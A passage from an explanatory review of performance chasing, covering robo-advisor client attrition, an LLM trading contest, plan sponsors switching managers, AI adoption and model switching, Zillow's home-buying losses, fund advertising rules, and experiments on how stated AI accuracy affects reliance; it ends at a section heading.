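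People also compare a robo-advisor's returns with their own. In *The Relationship Between Performance and Trust in AI in E-Finance* (Maier, Menold and McComb, 2022), 45 people divided their money between four imaginary stocks and a robo-advisor over 30 turns. When participants changed the robo-advisor's share, they raised it by about 11.5 percentage points after it had beaten their own return by 10 points in the previous turn. The difference between the two returns predicted changes better than the robo-advisor's return alone.

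Participants changed the amount they gave the robo-advisor only about once every three turns, and less often as the experiment went on. The researchers also made the robo-advisor underperform the participant more often when the participant gave it more money. The experiment therefore shows how people react to results, but not whether those reactions would improve their returns with an ordinary robo-advisor.

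### Who leaves after losses

The largest body of evidence on clients leaving a robo-advisor comes from a hybrid service run by the US investment company Vanguard. An algorithm chose each client's portfolio, mostly of index funds, and a human advisor explained the plan and helped with matters such as taxes. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, analyzed data on about 55,000 clients from 2014 to 2018. The average client was 64 and had about $758,000 in the service.

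The service assigned advisors based on who had time for a new client, which was close to random, so Greig and colleagues could test how the advisor affected the client's decision to stay. For each client, they classified the advisor as high-retention or low-retention by how many of the advisor's other clients stayed, so that the client's own departure could not affect the classification. The advisors had practically no influence on the portfolios or their returns.

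This table shows the percentage of clients who left each month:

| Client's return | Low-retention advisor | High-retention advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Average since joining was positive | 0.44% | 0.33% |
| Average since joining was negative | 0.62% | 0.43% |
| Last month was positive | 0.45% | just under 0.35% |
| Last month was negative | 0.58% | just under 0.35% |

With a low-retention advisor, negative average returns raised the rate of leaving by about 40%, which amounts to about two more clients in every thousand each month. Even in the worst case, more than 99% stayed each month. The period included no major stock market crash, so the figures are weak evidence of what clients would do in one.

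A negative return was weak evidence against the algorithm. Movements in the stock market, together with the share of each portfolio in stocks, explained over 75% of the variation in monthly returns. Most losses therefore came from market declines that would have hurt a similar portfolio under any manager. A client might still have a good reason to leave if the loss showed that the portfolio was riskier than they could bear.

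High-retention advisors spent an average of 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for low-retention advisors, and arranged most of the extra meetings themselves. In falling markets, low-retention advisors talked to their clients more than usual but still lost some of them. Clients of low-retention advisors spent more time on the company's website than clients of high-retention advisors (467 minutes a year, compared with 401), perhaps looking for explanations their advisors hadn't given them.

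The exit surveys fit this account. Clients of low-retention advisors more often said they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the service's methods, while clients of high-retention advisors more often mentioned costs and performance. Among everyone who left, 29% wanted to manage their own money.

### Dislike, uncertainty and pessimism

Clients might leave an algorithm for several reasons, which call for different remedies. In a 2023 draft of the study, Greig and colleagues divided algorithm aversion into a continuing dislike of dealing with an algorithm, uncertainty about how good it is, and pessimism about its returns. In their model, clients learn from each return, much as investors do in Berk and Green's model, and leave when the service no longer seems worth the discomfort. Uncertain clients give each return more weight and so react more strongly to a bad month. Dislike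 and pessimism make clients more likely to leave regardless of the latest return.

Clients of high-retention advisors hardly reacted to falling markets, so the researchers inferred that these advisors removed about 90% of the effect of uncertainty. The advisors also lowered the yearly rate at which clients left in good markets by 23%, from 4.4% to 3.4%. That reduction could have come from less dislike or less pessimism.

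To separate the effect of initial pessimism from that of dislike, the researchers looked at clients who had been in the service longer. These clients should have learned what returns to expect, so their initial pessimism should no longer affect them. The high-retention advisors still lowered these clients' rate of leaving by 21%, which suggests that most of the original 23% reduction came from reducing dislike.

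Rossi (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors*, finds that when the market fell, the monthly rate of leaving low-retention advisors rose by 0.22 percentage points among newer clients. Among longer-standing clients it rose by only 0.04 points, which could have been chance. The longer-standing clients may have learned from seeing more of the advisor's record. They may also have been calmer from the start, since people who react strongly to losses tend to leave early.

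The 2025 version of the study estimated the model in full and found that clients of high-retention advisors began with as much confidence as about 20 years of returns would justify, compared with 12 years for clients of low-retention advisors. If a year's return is 20 points lower than expected, the first group should lower its estimate of the average yearly return by only about 1 point and the second by about 1.5.

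The better advisors also provided a continuing benefit that clients valued as much as an extra 0.3 percentage points of return a year, roughly the service's fee. This benefit accounted for more of the advisors' value than the added confidence did. The model can't show whether advisors reduced a dislike of algorithms or clients simply enjoyed having someone look after them. Every client had a human advisor and an automated portfolio, so the study had no human-managed portfolios for comparison. Greig and colleagues acknowledge that the same human skills might matter just as much to clients with human-managed portfolios.

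### Chasing trends inside the portfolio

A robo-advisor may also make its clients less likely to chase performance in their other choices. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi found that investors became less prone to trend chasing (buying stocks because their prices have recently risen) after adopting one, although the habit didn't disappear.

Choosing investments is a separate decision from whether to keep the advisor. A client could stop chasing popular stocks because software suggests the trades, and still turn the software off after a bad month. For instance, the lending platform's robo-advisor selected loans by their estimated risk, but people decided when to use it partly based on the previous month's defaults.

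### Alpha Arena

The trading contest Alpha Arena shows how quickly a short public record can reverse. The AI lab nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade with from October 18 to November 3, 2025. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max won with $12,231 and DeepSeek came second with $10,489. The other four, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, finished with $4,126 to $5,799.

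DeepSeek led at one point with a profit of more than $13,000, but its final profit was only $489. Someone who had copied its trades from the start would have gained about 5%, before any fees. Someone who began at its peak, when its record looked best, would have lost about 54%. This is an extreme version of the investor return gap, because the late investor would have lost money rather than just earned less.

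Some cryptocurrency exchanges offered to copy such models' trades automatically for customers. This made it easy to act on the rankings, but the offers don't show how many customers did so or what they earned.

The final ranking was also weak evidence of skill. If each of the six models had an independent 50% chance of making a profit, at least one would do so 98% of the time. Sixteen days in one market can't show how a model would trade in different conditions. Nof1's founder, Jay Zhang, said that language models handle numerical time series badly, yet the contest gave them little else to work with. The lab planned to test several sets of instructions and variations of each model in the next season, so the winner's record would apply only loosely to those systems.

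## How organizations adopt, switch and drop advisors

Pension plans, endowments and foundations, which finance researchers call plan sponsors, hire outside firms to invest much of their money. They have committees, paid consultants and long records to study, so they seem better placed than a household to tell whether a firm is skilled or lucky.

*The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) examined 3,400 plan sponsors' decisions to hire and fire investment firms between 1994 and 2003. Sponsors hired firms that had recently beaten their benchmarks by a large margin, but on average those firms did not beat them after being hired. Sponsors fired firms for many reasons, including poor returns. After being fired, the firms usually earned returns that were indistinguishable from their benchmarks' and sometimes higher.

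The most useful test compares the firms that sponsors fired with the firms they hired as replacements. NAPA-Net, a trade publication for retirement plan advisors, reports that the fired firms had beaten their benchmarks by an average of 2.03% over the three years before the switch, and the replacements by 11.55%. Over the next three years, it reports, the fired firms did better by an average of 1.03 percentage points. Goyal and Wahal treat that last difference as no difference, so the sponsors neither gained nor clearly lost in returns. But they also paid to switch, and Jones and Martinez, in *Institutional Investor Expectations, Manager Performance, and Fund Flows*, cite costs of 1% to 2% of the money moved.

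LeCompte reports in *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* that an earlier draft, from May 2006, reached a harsher conclusion, that sponsors would have earned more by keeping their existing managers, even before counting the cost of switching. The draft also suggests that a good record predicted later returns better in some markets than in others. Firms hired to invest in US stocks had beaten the market by 12.0% over the three years before they were hired, but by only 0.7% afterward. For international stocks, the figures were 15.5% and 9.8%. The draft covered 8,204 hirings but only 910 firings, so it offers much less evidence about dismissed firms.

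Committees also favor people they know. Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2023), in *Choosing Investment Managers*, studied 5,245 hiring decisions by 1,336 US sponsors from 2002 to 2017. Among firms that offered the relevant kind of investment at the time, the average firm had a 0.96% chance of being hired. A personal connection to the sponsor raised a firm's chance by about 18%, and a strong connection raised it by 69%. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past performance raised it by about 29%.

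Connected firms earned no higher returns after hiring and charged no lower fees, which suggests that sponsors learned nothing useful from connections that they couldn't have learned from the record. Over three years, the firms that sponsors hired earned 0.93 percentage points less in total than the firms they could have hired instead. Public pension plans accounted for the whole shortfall.

### Why a committee may chase results

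Committee members may follow past returns even when they don't expect those returns to continue. Jones and Martinez used surveys from 1999 to 2011 in which plan sponsors rated the investment firms they employed and said how well they expected each one to do. Moving from the bottom to the top of the past-performance ranking brought a firm about 30% more assets, while the same move in the ranking of expected performance had at most a small effect. Consultants' recommendations also attracted money, regardless of what sponsors themselves expected.

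Jones and Martinez conclude that sponsors choose what they can most easily defend to their superiors, to other stakeholders and possibly in court. Another possibility is that the respondent, most often a chief investment officer, had different expectations from the committee that made the decision. In either case, the organization did not act on the forecast its respondent gave. That may have cost its members little, since neither past returns nor the sponsors' expectations reliably predicted later results.

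Fear of blame can lead a committee to hire a firm it believes is worse. In an invented example, a committee thinks that its current firm, which has done badly, has a 30% chance of trailing its benchmark over the next three years, and that a firm with excellent recent results has a 50% chance. The members would face 10 units of blame if the current firm failed again, because they kept a firm with a bad record, but only 4 if the new firm failed, because anyone would have hired it. Expected blame is therefore 3 units for staying and 2 for switching, so they switch.

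Fixed review dates add to the pressure. Investment writer Swedroe says institutions typically review firms every three years. Suppose an investment firm beats its benchmark by an average of 1 percentage point a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points. It will still trail the benchmark in about 36% of three-year periods. A committee that fires any firm trailing at its review has about a 74% chance of firing this one within nine years. Some sponsors first put a weak firm on a watch list for several months, but a few more months of returns add little evidence.

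Other people may also encourage a committee to act. NAPA-Net describes advisors who win clients by pointing to the weakest funds in a rival's selection, and lawyers who look for retirement plans to sue. Wahal told Institutional Investor that sponsors may "have to show they're doing some work." Wahal also thinks firing a persistently poor firm can be useful because it keeps the others from becoming complacent.

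Once a committee fires a firm, it has little reason to track that firm's returns, so it may never learn that the decision was a mistake. Goyal and Wahal could compare fired firms with their replacements only because they had later returns for both.

### Adopting AI

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. A WeWork analysis in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* gives a figure of 21.7% for July. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports about a quarter by December.

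Older figures are not comparable with newer ones because the Census Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used in "producing goods or services," and it now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Businesses seem to adopt AI roughly when they plan to. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use it within six months, and by the end of June the actual rate was in line with those plans. This suggests that adoption doesn't depend much on the latest month's results, although the total could be the same if some firms started early and others backed out.

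The adoption rate, like a fund's net flow, doesn't show how many businesses start and how many stop. A rise from 18% to 22% could mean that 4% of businesses started using AI and none stopped, or that 10% started and 6% stopped. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau surveys the same firms every 12 weeks for a year. The Bureau's records could therefore help show how many firms stop using AI, but a count of users doesn't measure how accurate their AI was.

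An organization's official decision may also differ from what its staff do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. Some of those workers used it even though their employer had not formally adopted it. Employees could therefore keep consulting an AI advisor after their company drops it.

### Abandoned projects

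S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports that the share of companies that abandoned most of their AI projects before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. This figure is widely quoted, but the survey took place in October and November 2024, so it reflects experience with models that are now very old.

The 42% refers to proof-of-concept projects, not to systems that companies had come to rely on. Respondents estimated what percentage of these projects their organization had abandoned. A company that tries ten ideas and keeps the best four has abandoned most of its projects, and may have been right to. Johnson & Johnson, according to the blogger kcalhoon, started about 900 AI projects and later cut them to fewer than 90.

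Organizations named doubts about accuracy about as often as several other problems. In the S&P survey, 29% named confidence in accuracy as a challenge, 29% budgets, 28% resistance from staff, 27% resistance from customers and 27% a lack of skills. A summary of the same survey (S&P Global, 2025) reports that for generative AI in particular, 38% named data privacy, 38% security and 37% cost. These answers concern AI projects in general, so we can't tell from them why a company dropped a particular one.

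Organizations adopted more AI despite disappointing results. The share that saw a benefit to revenue growth fell from 81% to 76%, and 46% of those using generative AI reported no strong benefit for any business objective. Yet 60% had put generative AI into use, though only 47% had expected to a year earlier. S&P's analysts describe senior executives who were anxious not to be among the "have-nots," which suggests that they followed fashion more than their own results.

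More recent work by the same company has similar findings. S&P Global (2026) reports that utilities and oil and gas companies were still planning AI investment despite mixed outcomes. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) discusses a newer survey in which many projects were stuck in limited deployment. Organizations thought most projects delivered value, but they had trouble measuring the return on their investment consistently, which limits how precisely they can respond to results.

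### Switching between models

Software developers can change AI suppliers much faster than a pension plan can change investment firms. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to hundreds of models, a developer can switch by changing the model's name in a program.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed 62 model versions that were among the most capable when they appeared. The median version's share of OpenRouter revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% within a year. Newer versions from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share, and price competition explained almost none of the loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of the revenue in early 2025, but only about a quarter of that share remained four weeks after Anthropic released a successor.

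The old models these buyers left had not become less accurate. A version's capability is fixed at release, so it falls behind only when better alternatives appear. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an advantage of one standard deviation on a scale built from benchmark tests multiplies a model's share by about 15. So although these buyers resemble extreme performance chasers, they seem to respond to measured capability, or to features that come with it, rather than to a recent run of errors. If the newer model is also better at the buyer's own work, switching to it is good calibration.

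The timing of releases can't prove that they caused the moves. The older model's share fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a rival released a comparable model, and by about 21% in the rare four-week periods without such a release nearby. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely on which models gained the lost share.

A falling share also overstates how many customers leave. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical leading version's first year, while the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before. Some of the shift therefore reflects new business going to new models, although Zhang and colleagues found that versions also lost share within individual applications.

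MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports the surprising finding that older models often keep their users. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) suggests that companies may keep using a version after stronger ones appear because it has passed their tests and they have adjusted their instructions to suit it. OpenRouter's data may understate this reluctance to switch, since it leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts.

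Small price differences seem to have little effect on which models people use. *State of AI* (2026) found that a 10% lower price was associated with only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Large differences may matter more. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) cites research finding that closed models, which only their developers can license, handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic from May to September 2025, at roughly six times the price of open ones. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US labs handled only 23% of the traffic, though their total use was still growing. Open models' lower prices and improved quality could both have contributed.

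Companies often try a second model without switching to it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In these data, the share of firms using several models rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent more than 90% of their work to one model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. Such experimentation is a sensible way to build a track record for the second model, if the firm gives both models similar tasks and checks the answers.

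### Zillow's home-buying business

The property website Zillow is a well-known case of a company that stopped relying on an algorithm. In 2018 it began to buy homes directly from owners, repair them and resell them. To set its offers, it had to forecast what each home would sell for three to six months later. It aimed to come within about 2 percentage points of breaking even.

In the second quarter of 2021 the business did much better than that, because house prices had risen faster than Zillow had forecast. It bought 3,805 homes that quarter and 9,680 in the next. Then price growth slowed. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million and expected to lose 5% to 7% on those it sold in the fourth quarter.

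Zillow's buying so many more homes after a good quarter looks like performance chasing. The unexpected profit came from a forecasting error that happened to favor the company. But Zillow also wanted to expand to catch up with its rival Opendoor. The Wall Street Journal later reported that managers had raised offers to win more purchases, so the algorithm was probably not responsible for all of the losses.

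Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, reasonably concluded that house prices were much harder to predict than the company had thought. If the average profit margin each quarter follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a loss of 6% or more should happen about once in 740 quarters. If the standard deviation is 4 points, it should happen about once in 15. The loss was therefore strong evidence that Zillow had underestimated the size of its errors, but weak evidence that the forecasts had become less accurate or that a human appraiser would have done better.

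Zillow's record was also shorter than it looked. The company had sold thousands of homes, but an unexpected slowdown affects all the homes it owns at the time. Suppose each home's forecast has its own random error, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and all the forecasts share a market error, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The average error on 7,000 homes then still has a standard deviation of just over 4 points, because averaging over more homes cancels out only the individual errors. Zillow had little more than a dozen quarters of experience from which to learn about the market error.

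Stopping was probably justified, because Zillow's margins were too thin to absorb errors of this size and it could simply stop buying homes. Opendoor stayed in the business and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when the housing market weakened. That loss shows the risk was real, though a stronger market might have made staying profitable. Zillow kept publishing its home value estimates. An estimate that is off by 5% can still help an owner choose an asking price, even if a company would lose money buying thousands of homes at that price.

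### The missing follow-up

Research on AI still lacks a comparison like Goyal and Wahal's, which measured how fired investment managers and their replacements performed after the switch. OpenRouter's data shows which models buyers chose, but not whether the models' answers were right. S&P's figures cover abandoned projects, but not how well the replacements worked.

A comparable study would start with organizations that had replaced one AI system with another. It would record the results they had seen and their reasons for switching, then measure both systems' accuracy on the same new cases. If an organization had gone back to human judgment, the study would compare its staff's accuracy with that of the AI it had dropped.

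Researchers could do this more directly for AI than for investment firms, because they can give the old and new models exactly the same cases. They would need to do so before the developer stopped offering the old version, which Zhang and colleagues found happens after a median of about 16 months. The study should also test other models the organization could have chosen, as Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz did with investment firms. Otherwise, a move from a poor system to a mediocre one would look like a success even if a much better one had been available.

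## What rules on publishing fund performance require and how investors respond

Investors respond to the results they see, and fund companies have some control over which results those are. A company can quote a fund's best year, close its losing funds so that only good records remain, or advertise what a strategy would have earned if it had been used. These figures can mislead new investors about what to expect even if they are calculated correctly.

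### Hidden failures

Suppose a company runs ten funds whose returns range from 9 points below the market to 9 points above it, in steps of 2. On average they match the market. If the company closes the worst three, the other seven have beaten the market by an average of 3 points, although nobody has managed money any better. Researchers call this distortion survivorship bias.

A company can get a similar effect through incubation, starting several small funds privately and later opening some of them to the public. One of the funds will probably have an impressive record by chance, like the best of 20 equally good advisors. Evans (2010) found in *Mutual Fund Incubation* that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk. When they opened to the public, they attracted more money than other funds but then stopped outperforming them. Darden School of Business' *Watch Out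 for Fairy Tale Returns* describes a firm that incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, and its public performance was mediocre.

Subsidies, as well as luck, may explain the good early returns. According to *Star Creation*, some companies subsidize funds during incubation and stop once they sell them to the public. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many of the funds released had done worse than other funds during incubation. These tended to be kinds of funds that attract a lot of money anyway.

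When fund companies do select on performance, they seem to use the figure that investors notice most. *Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans, 2009) found that companies were more likely to open incubated funds with high total returns and to close older funds with low ones. Risk-adjusted returns, which are a better guide to skill, were unrelated to either decision.

Companies also choose which of their public funds to advertise. *Selling the Outlier* (Taha, 2015) describes a study by Jonathan Koehler and Molly Mercer of advertisements in two business magazines. The typical advertised fund ranked at the 79th percentile of its own company's stock funds over one year, and at the 88th over five and ten years. Another study Taha cites found that advertised funds drew about 20% more money than similar funds without advertisements.

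### Rules on time periods and simulated results

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) limits how fund companies choose the periods for which they advertise returns. Under its Rule 482, as Taha describes it, an advertisement that gives a stock fund's past returns must include the fund's average yearly return over the last one, five and ten years. If the fund is younger than any of these periods, the advertisement must instead give the return since the fund began. Companies may add other periods but may not show them more prominently. They must also tell readers where to find returns up to the latest month-end, which makes it harder to end the record at a flattering date.

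One fixed period would not be enough, because a bad year eventually drops out of it. Suppose a fund loses 40% in its first year and gains 10% in each of the next five. Its average return over the first five years is −2.6% a year. One year later, the five-year average no longer includes the loss and rises to 10%, although the latest year was no better than the four before it. The return since the fund began, which must also appear, is still −0.6% a year.

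Rule 482 does not control which funds a company advertises, so a company with 30 funds can give all the required figures for its best two and never mention the others.

The SEC has a separate rule for advertising by investment advisers, the firms that manage money for clients. The current version, published in *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), also requires one-, five- and ten-year results, except for private funds. These periods must end no earlier than the most recent calendar year-end, according to the SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2021).

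This rule also covers hypothetical performance. The Investment Adviser Association's *Marketing Rule Outline* (2023) lists the main kinds as model portfolio results, backtests (which apply a strategy to old market data), and targets or projections. Backtests are especially easy to abuse because a firm can try thousands of strategies on the same data and show only the best.

The SEC allows a firm to advertise hypothetical performance only if it has policies to ensure that the results are relevant to the intended audience's finances and goals, and gives that audience enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations. An ordinary message to one person usually isn't an advertisement under the rule, but K&L Gates' *Marketing & Advertising Checklist* (2023) notes that it can become one if it includes hypothetical performance. Most enforcement actions under the rule have involved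 hypothetical performance, according to Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule*.

Recent changes have been small. *SEC Staff Issues Two New FAQs on Marketing Rule* (Allensworth, Porter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SEC's staff issued guidance in March 2025 and again on January 15, 2026. The 2026 guidance concerns returns after fees. For example, if a strategy earned 10% before fees, past clients who paid 0.5% kept about 9.5%, but new clients who will pay 1% would have kept about 9%. A footnote to the rule seemed to require firms to use the higher fee when new clients will pay more than past clients did. Dechert's *Practical Takeaways from SEC's Latest Marketing FAQs* explains that firms may now show the effect of the difference in other ways, as long as the result isn't misleading.

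### Counting every comparable account

The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) deal more directly with hidden failures. CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, maintains these voluntary standards. An investment firm that complies must group its accounts into composites. CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards Handbook for Firms* (2021) defines a composite as one or more portfolios with a similar mandate, objective or strategy. A composite's return is the asset-weighted average of its portfolios' returns.

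Suppose a firm runs the same strategy for three clients, whose accounts of $60 million, $30 million and $10 million return 4%, 8% and 20% respectively. The firm could advertise only the 20%, but the composite return, which weights each account by its size, is 6.8%.

Every real account that pays fees and leaves investment decisions to the firm must be in at least one composite. According to CFA Institute's *Q & A Database*, without this rule a firm could leave out its poor performers by placing them in groups it never markets. Firms must also disclose that a full list of their composites is available. When a client leaves, the account's past results stay in the composite's record, which prevents survivorship bias.

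The rule differs slightly for pooled funds, which combine many investors' money. Under the 2020 edition, a firm must include them only in composites whose definition they meet, according to *Enabling Firms to Present Pooled Fund Specific Performance*. The firm must also give prospective clients a report that represents the strategy on offer, a requirement CFA Institute repeats in *Requirements Outside the Provisions for Firms* (2025).

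Simulated accounts can't go into a composite. Firms may show simulated results as supplemental information but may not link them to real results, as The Spaulding Group's *All actual, fee paying, discretionary accounts* explains. A firm therefore can't join five years of backtesting to one real year and present them as a six-year record.

The standards still seem to allow incubation. Firms can choose whether to include accounts that pay no fees, so they could leave a failed trial fund out of the record if it held only their own money.

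### What warnings do

US fund advertisements that show past returns must also warn that past performance does not guarantee future results. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested this warning with an advertisement for a fictional fund that had beaten its peers. More than 500 students at two universities took part, according to Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading*. Students who saw the standard warning were as willing to invest as those who saw no warning, and they expected equally high returns.

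A stronger version told readers not to expect the fund's performance to continue, that funds that had beaten their peers "generally do not outperform them in the future", and that strong past performance is often a matter of chance. Taha reports that this warning lowered expectations and willingness to invest by 12% to 23%, depending on the measure. Mercer and colleagues think their experiment probably overstates how well warnings work, because the students read the advertisement more carefully than someone flipping through a magazine would.

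Repeated experience doesn't make the standard warning effective. In experiments by Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, people chose between two simulated funds 60 times. Some saw the standard warning on the screen throughout, while others saw a message that some investors rely on past returns, but that cheap funds go on to do best. This table shows how often each group chose the cheaper fund.

| Participants and type of fund | No warning | Standard warning | Message about fees |
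|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced investors, index funds | 86% | 84% | not tested |
| Experienced investors, actively managed funds | 79% | 78% | 91% |
| Inexperienced investors, index funds | 66% | 66% | 89% |

The small differences between the first two columns could be due to chance. But the standard warning seems to have led people with low financial literacy to choose the expensive fund more often. With actively managed funds, it also made experienced investors follow the previous month's returns more closely.

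The message about fees worked much better, probably because it gave people something to do instead of chasing returns. Among inexperienced investors, it cut the average fee from about 0.30% to 0.16% a year. These investors followed good advice, but they may not have understood how little they could learn from a month's returns. They might also have followed bad advice if it had been given as confidently.

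### Why people misread the standard warning

People notice the standard warning and agree with it, but don't take it to mean that they should ignore past returns. In the first experiment in *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021), 167 people rated their agreement with interpretations of the warning from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). On average, they gave 7.0 to the interpretation that past performance is a "helpful but uncertain" guide and 4.3 to the interpretation that it is completely irrelevant. The first interpretation is natural, since even an excellent predictor doesn't guarantee results.

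The same experiment tested how the chart in an advertisement affects choice. Participants compared two funds with the same average return, one whose returns rose steadily from quarter to quarter and one whose returns followed no pattern. On a nine-point scale, where 5 meant no preference, average preference for the rising fund was 5.6 when the charts covered four quarters, 6.1 for seven and 7.0 for eleven. The standard warning made no measurable difference.

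Some participants may have preferred the rising fund because it looked less risky, so in a second experiment, 120 people saw only one fund. For some, Johnson and colleagues replaced the standard warning with a statement that, according to scientific research, funds can't do better than luck and their past performance is irrelevant. The average likelihood of buying fell from 6.6 to 5.7 out of 9. Moving the warning from the bottom of the advertisement to the top did not help.

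In a third experiment, 70 people compared a fund that showed eight quarters of good returns with one that showed four. Those who saw the standard warning preferred the fund with the longer record, while those who saw the stronger warning had no clear preference. But when participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between the funds, the standard-warning group put $604 into the fund with the longer record and the stronger-warning group put in $541, a difference that could be due to chance.

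The stronger statement also goes too far, because high fees make some poor returns likely to continue, and Roussanov and colleagues found that careful analysis could identify a few funds likely to do well. A warning that past returns are usually a weak guide, like the one Mercer and colleagues tested, is more accurate.

Ways of displaying returns that change people's choices in simple experiments don't always do so with real investments. Several earlier experiments found that people put more money into risky assets when they saw returns less often, over longer periods, or for a whole portfolio at once. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2015), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, found no such increase when participants invested in real mutual funds.

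### Saying what the number leaves out

Specific information about the missing results can work better than a general warning. In experiments by Koehler and Mercer that Taha describes, people saw an advertisement for two successful funds. Those who weren't told how many funds the company ran reacted as if these were its only two. Those who read in the advertisement that the company ran 30 funds discounted the returns heavily, and in one experiment they were no more willing to invest than people who had seen no returns.

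Participants learned little from the number 30, since people who hadn't seen it didn't assume the company was smaller. In a version with real funds from Fidelity, all but one participant agreed the company probably advertises funds with better-than-average records. They knew about the selection but didn't allow for it until the advertisement reminded them. But the reminder had no significant effect on people with below-average statistical reasoning skills, and most of the public may be closer to that group than the business students and expert investors in these experiments were.

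Another approach is to disclose the typical result. An experiment for the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates most US advertising, used testimonials from people who said they had lost 24 to 36 pounds on a diet program. Without a disclosure, 67% of readers believed that new users could expect to lose at least 20 pounds. When the advertisement added that the average user loses about 10 pounds, half that amount, the share fell to 46%.

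Taha concludes that regulators should consider banning advertisements of unusually good results, arguing that companies would have no reason to pay for them if disclosures made people ignore the results. But track records contain some information, which investors would lose under a ban. A complete composite keeps that information and includes the failures in the main figure, so readers don't have to correct for them. Rules about what a firm must count can therefore prevent some deception that a general warning does not. But even an honest average can attract too much money if it was high by luck.

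### Star ratings

Morningstar rates funds from one to five stars by comparing their past risk-adjusted returns with those of similar funds. The top 10% get five stars and the next 22.5% get four, so funds at the 89th and 91st percentiles can have almost the same record but different ratings.

Del Guercio and Tkac (2008), in *Star Power*, examined more than 10,000 rating changes and found that funds gained unusual amounts of money after an upgrade and lost money after a downgrade. Investors were responding to the change in the number of stars rather than the change in performance behind it. An earlier version of the study examined US stock funds receiving their first rating, which happens after three years. A first rating of five stars brought in an average of $26 million more than expected over six months, or 53% above normal.

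Investors who follow star ratings seem to be chasing past performance indirectly, but some of this behavior may be rational. *Star Ratings and the Incentives of Mutual Funds* presents a model in which a fund can gain and later lose an information advantage, and investors judge from its returns whether it still has one. In that model, a fund's reputation can move between a few distinct levels even though its performance changes smoothly. An upgrade then coincides with a real jump in expected performance, although the stars contain no new information. To tell whether investors are responding rationally or making a mistake, researchers need to compare the later returns of funds that barely gained a star with those of funds that barely missed one.

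## What an AI advisor's published record should contain

A US fund that advertises its past returns must give them for standard periods, but AI companies can mostly choose which results to publish and how. A fuller record is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. Researchers have tested this by giving people accuracy figures for an AI and observing their decisions.

### Stated accuracy and reliance

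In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 online workers to predict, with suggestions from a machine learning model, whether people at 40 speed dates wanted to see their dates again. Some workers got no accuracy figure. Others read that the model had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large earlier data set. Everyone saw the same suggestions, but workers who read 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than the rest. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no measurable difference.

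Halfway through, the workers learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 dates. The figure they had read at the start explained 6.1% of the variation in how often they switched before this feedback, and only 1.4% afterwards.

That is a large response to 20 results. The stated figures came from tests on 500 people, so someone who weighted every case equally would have lowered an estimate of 90% only to 89.6%. The workers seem to have given the recent results much more weight, as performance chasers would. However, they knew only that the earlier data set was large, and they may have doubted that it resembled the dates they were judging. Yin and colleagues point out that a model's test data can differ greatly from the cases it is used on.

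Enough early mistakes could outweigh a model's stated accuracy. In a second experiment, when the model had been right on only 55% of the first 20 dates, a stated accuracy of 90% no longer gave it a measurable advantage over one of 60%. In a third, which used stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the stated accuracy still made a difference.

People may also treat any accuracy figure as a recommendation. In Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to tell genuine reviews from deceptive ones with a machine's help. They trusted the machine more when told it was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, than when given no figure. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency (how many answers out of a given number would be right).

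### Effects on the final decision

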